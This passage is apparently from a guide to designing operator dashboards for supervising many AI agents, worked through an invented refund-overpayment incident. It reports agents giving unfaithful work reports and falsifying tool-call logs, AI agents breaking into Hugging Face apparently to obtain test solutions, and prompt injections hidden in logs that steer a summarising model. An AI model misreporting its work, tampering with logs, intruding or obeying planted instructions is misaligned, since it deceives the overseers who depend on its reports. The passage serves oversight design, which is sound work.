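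The reasoning behind these limits applies to agents, but the numbers may not. The IChemE Safety Centre says its benchmarks fit process plants with central control rooms, and that other industries need to calibrate their own. An operator who has to read several traces to check one alert might need twenty minutes, so one alert every ten minutes would be twice what she can handle. A company should time how long its own operators take to check an alert before it adopts a limit.

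Plant alarms also differ from judges' alerts in meaning. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as indicating a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", and HSE wants every alarm to have a defined response. An alert that something might be broken doesn't qualify as an alarm until someone has checked it. The 109 alerts in the example above, spread over 24 hours, would average fewer than one every ten minutes, which is within the plant limit even though 92% of them are false.

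The flood threshold is the easiest limit to borrow. The retailer's rule would raise 75 alerts every ten minutes, more than seven times the threshold. Whatever the exact limit for agents turns out to be, no operator could work through that many one at a time. Grouping combines them all into one entry.

### How many agents one operator can supervise

Researchers who study human-robot teams have a formula for the number of robots one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out:

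fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. If one of the retailer's agents can run for 57 minutes before it needs someone, and each interaction takes 3 minutes, the fan-out, or the number of agents one operator can handle, is (57 + 3) / 3 = 20. The retailer would need two operators for its 40 agents.

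That figure holds only on a normal day. Since 09:00, each of the 12 affected agents has issued an excessive refund about every 1.6 minutes. With a neglect time of 1.6 minutes, the fan-out falls to about 1.5. An operator handling the agents one at a time could keep up with only one or two, so she has to be able to see and stop them as a group.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a version of the formula that divides activity time (how long a robot makes progress after a command) by interaction time. Eight people guided simulated robots through mazes, with 18 robots available to each. With robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, the average fan-out, or number of robots a person could run, was 5.1. Lowering the display's resolution so that people had to scroll reduced it to 4.0 with the same kind of robot.

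Their breakdown of interaction time suggests why. It includes choosing which robot needs attention next, recalling that robot's situation, solving the problem and giving the command. An operator can choose faster from a ranked queue and recall the situation faster with a clear incident page.

The formula has several weaknesses:

- **Measurement:** Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time directly, because most of it is thinking, so they calculated it from the formula they were testing. The results stopped fitting when people could barely run one robot.
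- **Waiting:** The formula ignores the time robots spend waiting for an operator to notice them. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a drone simulation, predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. It fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where operators stepped in only for exceptions. Cuts of that size would reduce the retailer's 20 agents per operator to 13, or to 7 in the worst case.
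- **Misjudgment:** *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The wider the gap, the further the real fan-out falls below the possible one. The study found that both of the most common models overestimate.

The last problem is probably worse with agents. Olsen and Wood's robots visibly stopped when they got stuck. An agent with an outdated policy keeps working and reports that it has completed its tasks, so the operator sees no reason to intervene. The retailer should treat 20 as an upper limit when planning staffing.

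### The queue at 09:20

With the fixed rule, a second check and grouping in place, the top of the operator's queue might look like this. The second and third incidents are also invented.

| Incident | Reason for its rank | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunds above the limit, 12 agents | £18,000 in excess payments; cancellation has to start by 09:45 | 150, from a fixed rule |
| 2. Duplicate order to a supplier, 1 agent | £30,000; cancellable until Friday | 1, from a fixed rule |
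| 3. Less relevant answers to delivery questions | No financial loss found; no deadline | 8, from a judge, unconfirmed |
| *Suppressed in the past day* | *The second check found no fault* | *91 (open list)* |

Each incident has one entry, however many alerts or agents it involves. Otherwise the refunds would fill the first 150 lines and push the duplicate order out of sight. Each entry should also have one owner. exida describes a control room where a single horn sounds for three operators, and each has to stop to work out whether the alarm is hers. A team that sends every alert to everyone on call creates the same extra work.

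The ranking depends on both harm and time left. The duplicate order involves more money, but it can wait until the operator has dealt with the refunds. (The estimate of harm must come from the part of the view on significance.) The first row gives 09:45, the latest time to start cancelling, because an operator who saw only the bank's 10:00 cut-off might start too late. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* supports giving time this much weight. In the studies of remote supervision it reviews, the time available to intervene was consistently among the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience.

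The operator also needs to see the reason for each rank, because she may have information the software lacks. If the bank has told her that today's batch will leave at 09:30, she can act faster. If the supplier closes early on Thursdays, the duplicate order may need to move up the queue. She couldn't make either correction from a red label alone. The queue should also show whether a rule or a judge raised each alert, since the two deserve different amounts of trust.

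### Suppressed alerts and early warnings

Filtering this much can hide early warnings. Just after 09:00 the refund incident consisted of one payment that was perhaps £120 too high. A queue ranked by harm would have put that payment near the bottom, or left it out, just when stopping the problem would have cost least.

The objection is right about the risk, but showing everything is also dangerous. The CSB (2019) found that the crew at an Oklahoma gas well had turned off the entire alarm system, probably because it raised so many unnecessary alarms. Without the alarms, the workers did not know that gas was entering the well, and five of them died in the blowout. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation. Sending more actions to a tiring reviewer eventually let more of the dangerous ones through, though the model assumed that reviewers tire in this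 way.

The software can keep counting alerts after it has hidden them. If the retailer's rule returned a hidden group to the queue after five similar alerts in ten minutes, the refund alerts would reappear in about 40 seconds at their average rate. A fault that produced one bad refund a day would never meet that condition, so the company also needs a count over a longer period. Some alerts should never be hidden. If an agent may be about to delete customer records that have no backup, the company should accept many false alarms to catch one real case.

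Operators also need a way to hide alerts. In process plants, this is called shelving: the operator temporarily removes a nuisance alarm from the list, usually with a time limit after which it can sound again. An agent operator could shelve alerts from a misfiring judge until the end of her shift. The next operator would see the judge's alerts again and decide whether to shelve them.

A record of suppressed alerts lets the company check whether its filters are hiding real incidents. The record should list each alert, when the software or the operator hid it, and under which rule. In the example of 10,000 runs, the second check dismissed about 91 alerts, and roughly one of them was real. A developer who read through those 91 the next day would probably find it. Nearly 9,900 other runs never raised an alert, and one of those was also bad. That run would not appear in the record, so the company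 would have to learn of it some other way, such as from a customer's complaint.

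## What happened: building an account from recorded actions

When the operator opens the refund incident at the top of her queue, she needs a short account of what the agents have done. Research on coding agents suggests that she should rely on the action log for this rather than on the agents' closing messages, which are self-reports. Using the log takes more work, because the closing messages are already in plain English and the log has to be made readable.

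### What agents leave out of their reports

A September 2026 study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' self-reports mention about one action in eleven. The study used 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. For each session, the researchers compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message. To compare prose with tool calls, they sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as executing commands, reading and writing.

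Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to / all logged actions)

Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with the necessary records. Much of this is because the reports were short relative to the sessions. The median session had 59 actions, the median report had four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. A four-claim report on a 59-action session therefore counts as omitting at least 55 actions, or 93%, however good it is. A claim such as "updated the payment handlers" counts as one action even if it describes ten edits.

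Recoverability estimates how much a reader could work out from the report alone. The researchers gave a language model each report, asked it to list the types of action the report implied, and compared the list with the log:

recoverability = 2 × matching actions / (actions listed + actions logged)

The F1 score, which falls if a model's list of actions includes wrong ones or misses real ones, averaged 0.202. A model that listed only four actions for a 59-action session would score 0.13 even if all four were right, because it missed the other 55.

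These scores show that a report can't replace the log, though what the report says may still be true. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher even in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

To test for drift toward the stated plan, the researchers used two more measures:

divergence = 1 − (longest sequence shared by plan and log / length of plan)

repair = (longest sequence shared by report and plan − longest sequence shared by report and log) / length of report

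A shared sequence is a set of steps that appear in the same order in both records, possibly with other steps in between. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads the file and edits it twice instead. Divergence is 1/3, because one of the three planned steps is missing. If the report describes reading, editing and testing, it shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so repair is also 1/3. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

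Median repair was zero across 2,327 sessions, and repair was positive in 38.7% of them, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The formulas themselves produce part of this pattern. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so repair cannot be above zero. Repair can rise further as divergence grows, so the correlation probably overstates the reports' drift toward the plan. The researchers do not infer any intent to mislead.

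### Claims with no action behind them

A report can also describe things that never happened. When simple matching rules could not classify a claim, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported it. A human coder then checked 99 of these claims without seeing the model's judgments.

| Human coder's verdict | Model judge accepted | Model judge rejected | Total |
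|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the log | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |

The human coder judged 63 of the 99 sampled claims unsupported, and the model judge accepted 37 of those 63. If an operator view had put a tick beside every claim the judge accepted, 37 of the 66 ticks in this sample would have been wrong. The judge estimated that 35.3% of claims overall lacked support. The researchers regard that figure as a lower bound and drew no conclusions from it. The human coder's rate can't replace it, because the sample contains only claims that were hard to match.

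In one case of an unsupported claim, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had only read and searched files. In another, it reported creating a numbered pull request (a proposed code change) when it had only inspected an earlier test run and read some files. The researchers suggest that an interface should link a claimed action to the tool call that performed it, and a claimed outcome to the action that verified it. If no verifying action exists, the interface can mark the claim as unverified.

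Developers catch some of these claims by challenging the agent. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 sessions, found that in 90.5% of episodes of misalignment the only harm to developers was lost effort or trust, but 91.49% of the visible resolutions required the developer to push back. A customer is unlikely to push back on an error that benefits them, such as a £120 overpayment.

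All these data come from coding agents, whose sessions are much longer than a refund conversation. A refund agent may make only two tool calls, one to look up the policy and one to issue the payment. If its closing message is "I checked our refund policy and issued your refund", the message omits neither call and the log supports both claims. The operator still can't see the overpayment, because the current limit appears in neither the message nor the log. She needs an account that compares the logged actions with information from outside the agent.

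### From raw records to a short account

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes a common sequence for producing summaries. Software first organises the logs, for example by time or component, and then selects the important evidence before a model writes the account. The table applies a version of this sequence to the 180 refunds, assuming the simple six-span trace for each one.

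| Step | What the retailer has afterwards |
|---|---|
| Collect | 1,080 spans, 180 payment records, the current refund limit, the prompt's version history |
| Put in order | The same records on one timeline |
| Drop routine steps | 180 policy lookups, 180 refunds, 1 prompt change |
| Group | The prompt change; the lookups that returned an outdated policy; 150 refunds above the limit; 30 within it |
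| Write and link | A few sentences, each with a link to its records |

Collecting records includes finding out which ones are missing. If no refunds appear for an agent, it may have issued none, or its records may not have arrived. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a record format that attaches a status to every search of the records: complete, gap, truncated or tampered. In the paper's test, AI agents answered 60 questions about whether a healthy service had failed during an incident elsewhere. They wrongly blamed the healthy service 26.7% of the time with conventional records and never with the new format. However, even a "complete" status covers only the activity that someone has set the software to record.

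The software has to allow for clock differences when it orders events. If the payment system's clock and the agents' clocks differ by a few seconds, a payment could appear to precede the lookup that led to it, although the prompt change would still appear before the refunds. The software should order events within a single run by the links in the trace, and use clock times to place the runs on a shared timeline.

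Deciding which steps are routine is harder, because the most common actions are rarely the most harmful. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 1,148 tool calls, about one in 310, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A filter that kept the most frequent actions would remove almost all of these. A better test is whether an action had an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, a changed file or permission, or a message to a customer. This is easier to check in He and Yu's format, which records state changes, with the old and new values, instead of lines of prose.

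Some steps that change nothing still belong in the account. A policy lookup only reads information, but the agent relied on the result when it issued the refund. The software should therefore include in the summary any lookup that the agent relied on for a consequential action, and leave out the others but keep their records.

He and Yu prove that no summary that discards information can answer every question about the original records. Suppose two mornings produce the same summary, "12 agents issued 180 refunds", but a particular customer received a refund on only one of them. Anyone who uses the summaries to check whether that customer received a refund will get the same answer for both mornings, so it will be wrong for one of them. A designer can't know which customer the operator will ask about, so the operator needs access to the full records.

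*Reusing Past Repairs Through Hierarchical Trajectory Abstraction for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a model to divide a run into groups of consecutive steps that share a purpose, with every step in exactly one group. Consecutive groups suit one agent working alone, but when 12 agents work at once, neighbouring events on the timeline may be unrelated, so the retailer should group events by effect. Each event should still belong to exactly one group so that the counts add up. For example, 150 refunds above the limit and 30 within it account for all 180.

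### Linking sentences to evidence

*Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) instructs its summarising model to attach source identifiers to each fact. If the evidence is insufficient, or the reader needs the exact original wording, the model must return a flag that sends the reader back to the source. An operator view could follow the same rule and display "not established" in place of any statement that lacks sufficient evidence.

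In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) assign a type to each link. Their system connects a claim to the actions and files that support it, and a result to the check that tested it. In one of their two examples, a coding agent's final status reported a single passing test run. The trace showed that the agent had tested the main feature first, then found and fixed an unusual case and tested that separately. A reviewer could see which test covered which behaviour. Both examples were demonstrations, and Kim, Miao and Liu did not measure whether reviewers worked faster or found more mistakes.

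LEDGER extracts its basic records with fixed rules, so the same session always produces the same records. A language model then groups the records and draws the links, and Kim and colleagues warn that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They suggest that future versions visibly distinguish recorded facts from a model's interpretation. The retailer can avoid most of this problem, because ordinary code can count refunds and compare amounts with a limit, and a fixed template can turn the results into sentences. The retailer needs a model mainly for incidents that have no template.

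A link also has to lead to something the operator can check quickly. If a sentence about 150 excessive refunds linked to all 1,080 spans, it would have a source, but she would have to repeat the whole analysis to verify it. The link should open a list of those 150 refunds, each with its amount beside the current limit.

Long runs may justify a more detailed view behind the link. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) displays a research agent's run as a tree of the directions it pursued, deferred or ruled out, with the agent's reasons and the files it produced. This would help someone reviewing several days of work, but it is more than an operator needs for a two-step refund.

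### How Hugging Face reconstructed an intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used its own language-model agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. These agents reconstructed the timeline, extracted signs of compromise, identified the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

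Hugging Face first tried leading models hosted by outside providers. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in-house. The company advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

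A retailer's refund records probably wouldn't trigger a guardrail, but the retailer should test its summariser on realistic incident records, including fraud and abusive messages, because it may not have time to find another model during an incident.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a fuller reconstruction that Hugging Face published on July 27. The reconstruction groups about 17,600 actions over four and a half days into about 6,280 clusters, and matches actions with Hugging Face's own platform logs. The clusters average fewer than three actions each. This detail is useful to an investigator, but reading every cluster at ten seconds each would take more than 17 hours. Most of the actions failed and led nowhere, according to Forlini, so an operator would need a much shorter account of the few that changed something. Hugging Face's summary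 gives part of that account by stating that the intruder accessed five customer datasets.

The reconstruction also shows why an account of actions should be cautious about motives. By then Hugging Face knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking abilities, and believed they had broken in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to the agents' reasoning and messages at OpenAI, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face was right to label its explanation as a belief. An operator can contain an incident without knowing the agents' motives, so the panel can leave them out.

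### Risks of model-written summaries

*DeepFaith* (2026) cites research by Kramer and colleagues, who found that fully automatic incident summaries often left out key details and introduced factual errors. Summaries were more reliable when people were involved in producing them. An operator with only minutes to act can't edit a long draft, so the software has to prevent as many of these errors as it can.

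**Omission.** During their investigation, Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Missing data is hard for a reader to spot, but software can detect it by checking totals. If the payment system recorded 180 refunds and the groups in the summary add up to 165, the panel should display the difference. The company should also decide in advance what a summary must never leave out, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. It has to make this choice because a thorough summary is too long. The 90 model answers in *SLS-Bench* (2026), a test of incident summaries, average 2,400 words, far more than an operator can read before deciding whether to stop refunds.

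**False fluency.** A language model can write confidently whether or not it has evidence. One of Wijk and colleagues' analysis agents described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model they used also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was deceptive. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, too much for the researchers to check thoroughly. The researchers still considered the agents' help essential, because they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without it.

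To limit false fluency, the software can refuse to display any sentence without a working evidence link, and can insert numbers itself rather than leaving them to the model. It should also withhold the agents' self-reports from the summariser or label them as claims, since a model that reads "task completed" 180 times may repeat it. It is also sensible to use a different model from the one under investigation. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and could not rule out that it had misled them. None of these measures ensures that a linked record supports its sentence, and user studies would have to test whether operators notice when it doesn't.

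**Hostile text.** Logs contain text from outside the company, including customers' messages, web pages and error messages. If someone hides an instruction in that text, a model that reads the log may follow it. For instance, a refund request could contain a line telling any AI system to describe the refund as correct. The researchers He and Yu placed 50 such instructions in operational records and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to diagnose the incidents. The instructions steered the model in 78% of trials with plain text logs and 62% with structured OpenTelemetry logs. Newer models may do better or worse, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

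The rate fell to zero when He and Yu stored outside text separately and gave the model only structured facts. The model never opened the stored text in 48 of the 50 trials, and in the other two the text was marked as untrusted. This is good evidence for keeping hostile text away from the summariser, but very little evidence for relying on warning labels. A refund summariser needs only the time, agent, amount, policy version and payment status. The customer's message can stay behind a link for the operator to read. If the model has to read outside text for a different incident, it should have no tools that can issue payments or close incidents.

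The log may also need checking. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified parts of the tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though every case they found was small and easy to spot. The retailer can guard against this by counting refunds from the payment system's records, which the agents cannot edit, and using the agents' logs to establish who issued them.

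### The panel for the refund incident

At 09:20, the panel could contain the account in the left column, with evidence links beside it. The right column shows what an agent might have written after one of the over-limit refunds.

| What happened | Evidence link | An agent's own version |
|---|---|---|
| 08:45: Someone changed the agents' prompt. | Prompt version history | No mention |
| From 09:00: Some policy lookups returned an outdated policy. | Lookup results | "I checked our refund policy." |
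| 09:00–09:20: 12 agents issued 180 refunds. | Payment records | "I issued your refund." |
| 150 exceeded the current limit, by £120 on average. | Amounts beside the limit | "Task completed." |
| Payment records complete to 09:20. | Coverage check | No mention |

The account, including its links, is fewer than 60 words long. The agent's version is shorter and contains no false statement, but the operator would have to read 180 messages like it and might still not learn that anyone had overpaid.

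The wording avoids "because" and "as a result", but a reader may still take a list in time order as an explanation and assume that the prompt change caused the bad lookups, or that the lookups caused every overpayment. The panel includes both events because both are on record and either could matter. The part of the view that deals with causes covers what role they played.

The second line depends on the retailer having recorded the lookup tool's results, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. Without those results, the line should read "Policy versions not recorded". The other lines could stay as they are because they come from the prompt's history, the payment system and the independent copy of the limit.

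The phrase "some policy lookups" is deliberately vague because the outdated policy may have reached more than the 12 agents. The linked lookup results would list every agent that received it, so the operator should open them before deciding how many agents to suspend.

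## What is happening now: showing live state

The account of the refund incident covers what the agents had done by 09:20. If the operator takes two minutes to read it, the agents will probably issue another 15 excessive refunds meanwhile. She also needs to know which agents are still working, whether the overpayments are continuing, and how old each figure on her screen is.

### Why past records do not give the present state

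A monitoring tool normally receives a span only after the operation has ended. An agent's trace therefore shows nothing new whether the agent is waiting three minutes for a slow payment service or its program has crashed. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* that this makes a crashed agent look like a slow one, and that other agents may keep calling it.

A missing record may mean that nothing happened, that the company keeps only a sample of its traces and dropped this one, or that the agent died. OpenTelemetry doesn't specify which to assume, so the interpretation depends on each monitoring tool's alert rules. Metrics can also miss brief conditions, such as one that lasts ten seconds when the software exports the metric once a minute.

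Suppose one of the overpaying agents has been issuing an excessive refund about every 1.6 minutes, then shows no activity for six minutes. It may have no customers, be waiting for a model's reply, or have crashed. If the operator assumes it has stopped and leaves it out when she suspends refunds, the agent could start overpaying again.

### What the Agent Status Protocol proposes

The Agent Status Protocol, or ASP, is a format in which agents report their current condition to a status server. The server combines the reports and sends each change to dashboards and other software. Gosmar and colleagues, who belong to the Linux Foundation's Open Voice Interoperability Initiative, published version 0.1 on 16 October 2026. It is a proposal that no standards body has reviewed or endorsed.

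ASP describes an agent along five dimensions that can change independently. The last column of the table shows how one of the overpaying refund agents would appear.

| Dimension | What it covers | Some of its states | Overpaying agent at 09:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Whether the agent is running and can take work | Idle, busy, paused, unreachable, crashed | Busy |
| Health | Whether it is able to do its work | Healthy, degraded, rate-limited, stalled | Healthy |
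| Task | How far each task has got | Queued, working, awaiting approval, completed, failed | One refund in progress, earlier ones completed |
| Floor | Whose turn it is when several agents share a conversation | Requesting the floor, has the floor, left | Not applicable |
| Governance | Restrictions after suspicious or forbidden behaviour | Normal, under review, quarantined, policy violation | Normal |

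Showing an agent's health separately from its task status prevents some confusion. A simpler display would show "waiting" both for an agent that needs a manager's approval and for one held up by a broken tool. In ASP, the first is healthy with a task awaiting approval, and the second has a health problem.

An agent can still overpay every customer and look normal on all five dimensions. The retailer could make this visible by connecting its refund-limit rule to the status server, so that breaking the rule sets the agent's governance state to "policy violation". The operator would still have to get the amounts from the payment system. Gosmar and colleagues keep prompts, outputs and user data out of ASP so that the status server doesn't become a second store of sensitive content.

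**Unreachable agents.** Each agent sends a heartbeat, a short message that shows it is still reporting, at an interval of 1 to 300 seconds that it declares in advance. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent unreachable. The extra time allows for one lost message and some network delay. In the draft's worked example, a web-browsing agent with a 10-second interval last reported at 17:01:39, and the server marked it unreachable at 17:02:04. With the longest permitted interval, an agent could be down for 12.5 minutes before the server marked it unreachable, which is half the time the refund operator has between 09:20 and 09:45.

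An agent that has stopped reporting may still be issuing refunds. ASP lets the server send it a test request, and if the agent answers, the fault is probably in its reporting. The operator would learn more from the payment system, which records any refund the agent issues.

Heartbeats are also less suited to agents that run only when needed. A company may start a customer-service agent for each conversation and shut it down afterwards, so silence between conversations is normal. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that the platform running such agents report on their behalf.

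**Stalled agents.** An agent can keep sending heartbeats while the part of its program that does the work is stuck. To detect this, the agent can include in its heartbeats a counter that it raises after each step, such as a model call or a tool call. If the agent has a task in progress and the counter hasn't moved for a set time, the server marks the agent stalled. The company should set that time separately for different kinds of work, because generating images can take much longer than generating text. Tasks waiting for approval or for another agent don't count as in progress. This check misses an agent that repeats the same useless tool call, because each call raises the counter.

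ASP uses different rules to resolve conflicting reports about an agent's health and governance. If the server marks an agent unreachable, or a supervising program reports that it has crashed, that overrides the agent's own report until the agent sends a new message. If another agent complains of repeated timeouts, the server keeps the original agent's health report and shows the complaint beside it. Gosmar and colleagues leave open whether several agents that agree should be able to change the health state. For governance, an operator outranks a guardrail (a program that checks agents' behaviour), and a guardrail outranks the agent, so an agent can't clear its own quarantine. An agent controlled by an attacker could still send false heartbeats indefinitely, and Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that no heartbeat check can reveal this by itself.

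They designed ASP to work on top of OpenTelemetry, which in their view lacks four properties:

- agreed names for the condition an agent is in, as opposed to what it did
- a fixed meaning for the absence of a signal
- a complete, ordered record of every change of state
- a rule for whose account of an agent prevails

A company could add its own version of each using OpenTelemetry's existing signals and its own alert rules. A shared protocol would most help a company that runs agents from several suppliers, since each supplier may define "degraded" differently.

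The draft includes a sample dashboard with invented data for twelve agents. A strip along the top has one coloured segment per agent, followed by totals. Below it, a table lists each agent's lifecycle, health, task and floor states and the age of its last heartbeat. The agents that most need attention come first. The top row shows an unreachable agent whose last known task is marked "stale", and the next shows a quarantined one. Other panels show who has the floor in a conversation and the latest state changes. Every state has a text label as well as a colour.

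Sorting by need is a good idea, but it wouldn't show the operator the full refund problem. Without a guardrail to flag them, the 12 overpaying agents would appear at the bottom of the table among the healthy ones. Even with a guardrail, the operator would see 12 separate rows and no total.

*Simple Agent Management Protocol (SAMP)* (Efstathiou, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a competitor to ASP, also at version 0.1. The two drafts define basic terms differently. In ASP, an "offline" agent has shut down cleanly, while in SAMP it is one that the management system can't reach. An operator who saw both on one screen could mistake a crash for a planned shutdown.

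SAMP points out that if the software reporting an agent's heartbeat runs inside the agent's own process, a crash stops both, and an attacker who controls the agent may also control its reports. Efstathiou wants each agent's profile to declare whether the agent and its reporting software share a process or a computer, and warns managers not to take the declaration as proof. SAMP also does not measure progress. A successful heartbeat exchange shows that the reporting software is reachable, but not whether the agent is doing its work correctly.

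As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that companies have adopted ASP, and no published outside criticism of it. Gosmar and colleagues list trials by independent adopters as future work. The draft is useful as a carefully argued set of states and rules, but nobody has shown that operators respond better with it.

### Finished, accepted and in need of attention

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from users about a simpler display. The researchers first interviewed 14 people who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Requests for clarification and errors needed an immediate response, but they were the signals people missed most consistently. People would return to a window and find that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

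The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool for planning and supervising coding agents. Its dashboard puts a card for each task in one of three columns: Done, Running Now or Next. A running card shows the files the agent has touched and a one-line summary of its activity. A language model checks the logs for prolonged inactivity, errors and requests for input. When it finds one, the card blinks, changes to "needs attention" and shows the reason in one line.

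When an agent reports that it has finished, the card shows this and prompts the developer to check the result. The task moves to Done only after the developer accepts it. On a refund dashboard built this way, all 180 refunds would start as "reported complete". Nobody would have time to accept them one by one, but a rule that applies the current refund limit could accept 30 and reject 150.

*TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation without a person. When the agent managing a piece of software development claims completion, a separate agent asks for evidence, such as test output, before the work counts as done. This saves human effort, but a checking agent that had received the same outdated refund policy would probably accept the overpayments.

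Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers at their company. Each worked on one small software project with it and another without it, using GitHub Copilot in both cases. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
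| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |
| Interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |

Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their current setup. By their own account, they became much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but not detectably better at correcting it. One said the display encouraged them to keep moving forward and made close inspection less likely. Nine participants saw no difference in how easy the agents' output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier with the ordinary tools.

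The study can't show how much of the gain came from the dashboard, because ParallelPilot also planned the work and kept notes. The study also did not require participants to review the code, so it did not measure whether they caught finished work that was wrong, which is the kind of error in the refund incident. Long and colleagues recommend giving users a quick way to see the evidence behind each status, which would let an operator open a "completed" refund and compare its amount with the limit.

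### Tracking the state of the incident

ASP and ParallelPilot both show the state of agents or their tasks, which can differ from the state of the incident. All 40 refund agents could be healthy while the overpayments grow. Later, all 40 could be paused while £18,000 still waits for the bank. The operator view therefore needs a separate field for the incident's state, with its own rules for changing it.

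| Incident state | Meaning | Evidence for entering it | In the refund incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | New harm is occurring, or nobody can rule it out | A new harmful action, or loss of the data that would reveal one | The number of over-limit refunds is rising |
| Contained | New harm has stopped, but the cause may remain | Records the agents can't edit show no new harm for long enough | The payment system has recorded no new over-limit refunds |
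| Being repaired | Staff are correcting the cause or undoing the harm | Containment still holds, and a named person has begun a repair | Staff are correcting the policy and cancelling payments |
| Over | The cause is fixed and staff have dealt with the harm | The repair passes a test, and a named person accepts it | Restarted agents pay correct amounts, and the bank or payment system confirms the cancellations |

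Any new over-limit refund, including one that appears after the agents restart, should return the incident to "growing". Losing the payment records should do the same, with a note that the reason is missing data. An operator may find this annoying during a brief network fault, but otherwise the screen would keep displaying "contained" when nobody could tell whether it was true.

Refunds can continue after an operator gives the command to suspend them. In ASP, an agent in the "draining" state takes no new work but finishes what it has, so a few more payments could appear. A payment may also still go out after the operator tries to cancel it. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), which describes a system for managing deployed agents, treats a heartbeat as proof only of recent reporting. To evaluate an action, its operators need the authorisation and evidence records, including a receipt from the service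 involved where one is available. For the retailer, that receipt would be confirmation from the bank or payment system that a payment will not go out.

How long must the overpayments stop before the incident counts as contained? If they arrive at random at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none is:

chance of no overpayments = e^(−rate × minutes)

If all 12 agents are still overpaying, at a combined 7.5 refunds a minute, the chance of a quiet minute is less than 0.1%. If the operator has stopped 11 and missed one, the remaining agent overpays about 0.6 times a minute, so it has a 54% chance of being quiet for one minute and about a 4% chance of being quiet for five. Five minutes of silence is therefore reasonable evidence that all 12 have stopped. For an agent that handles one refund an hour, the operator would need to wait far longer or check directly that the payment system now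 refuses its requests.

The view also has to confirm that refunds have stopped appearing because the agents stopped, not because the data feed broke. If the operator suspends only the 12 known agents, refunds from the others should keep arriving, which shows that the feed works. If she suspends all 40, no refunds will arrive, so the view has to check the connection another way, such as by querying the payment system for the time of its latest record.

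An incident can still have a deadline after it is contained. Once the agents stop overpaying, the number of bad payments stops growing, but the company can cancel them only before 10:00. The field should therefore read "Contained: cancel payments before 10:00", so that the operator doesn't think "contained" means they can wait.

### What the live panel should show

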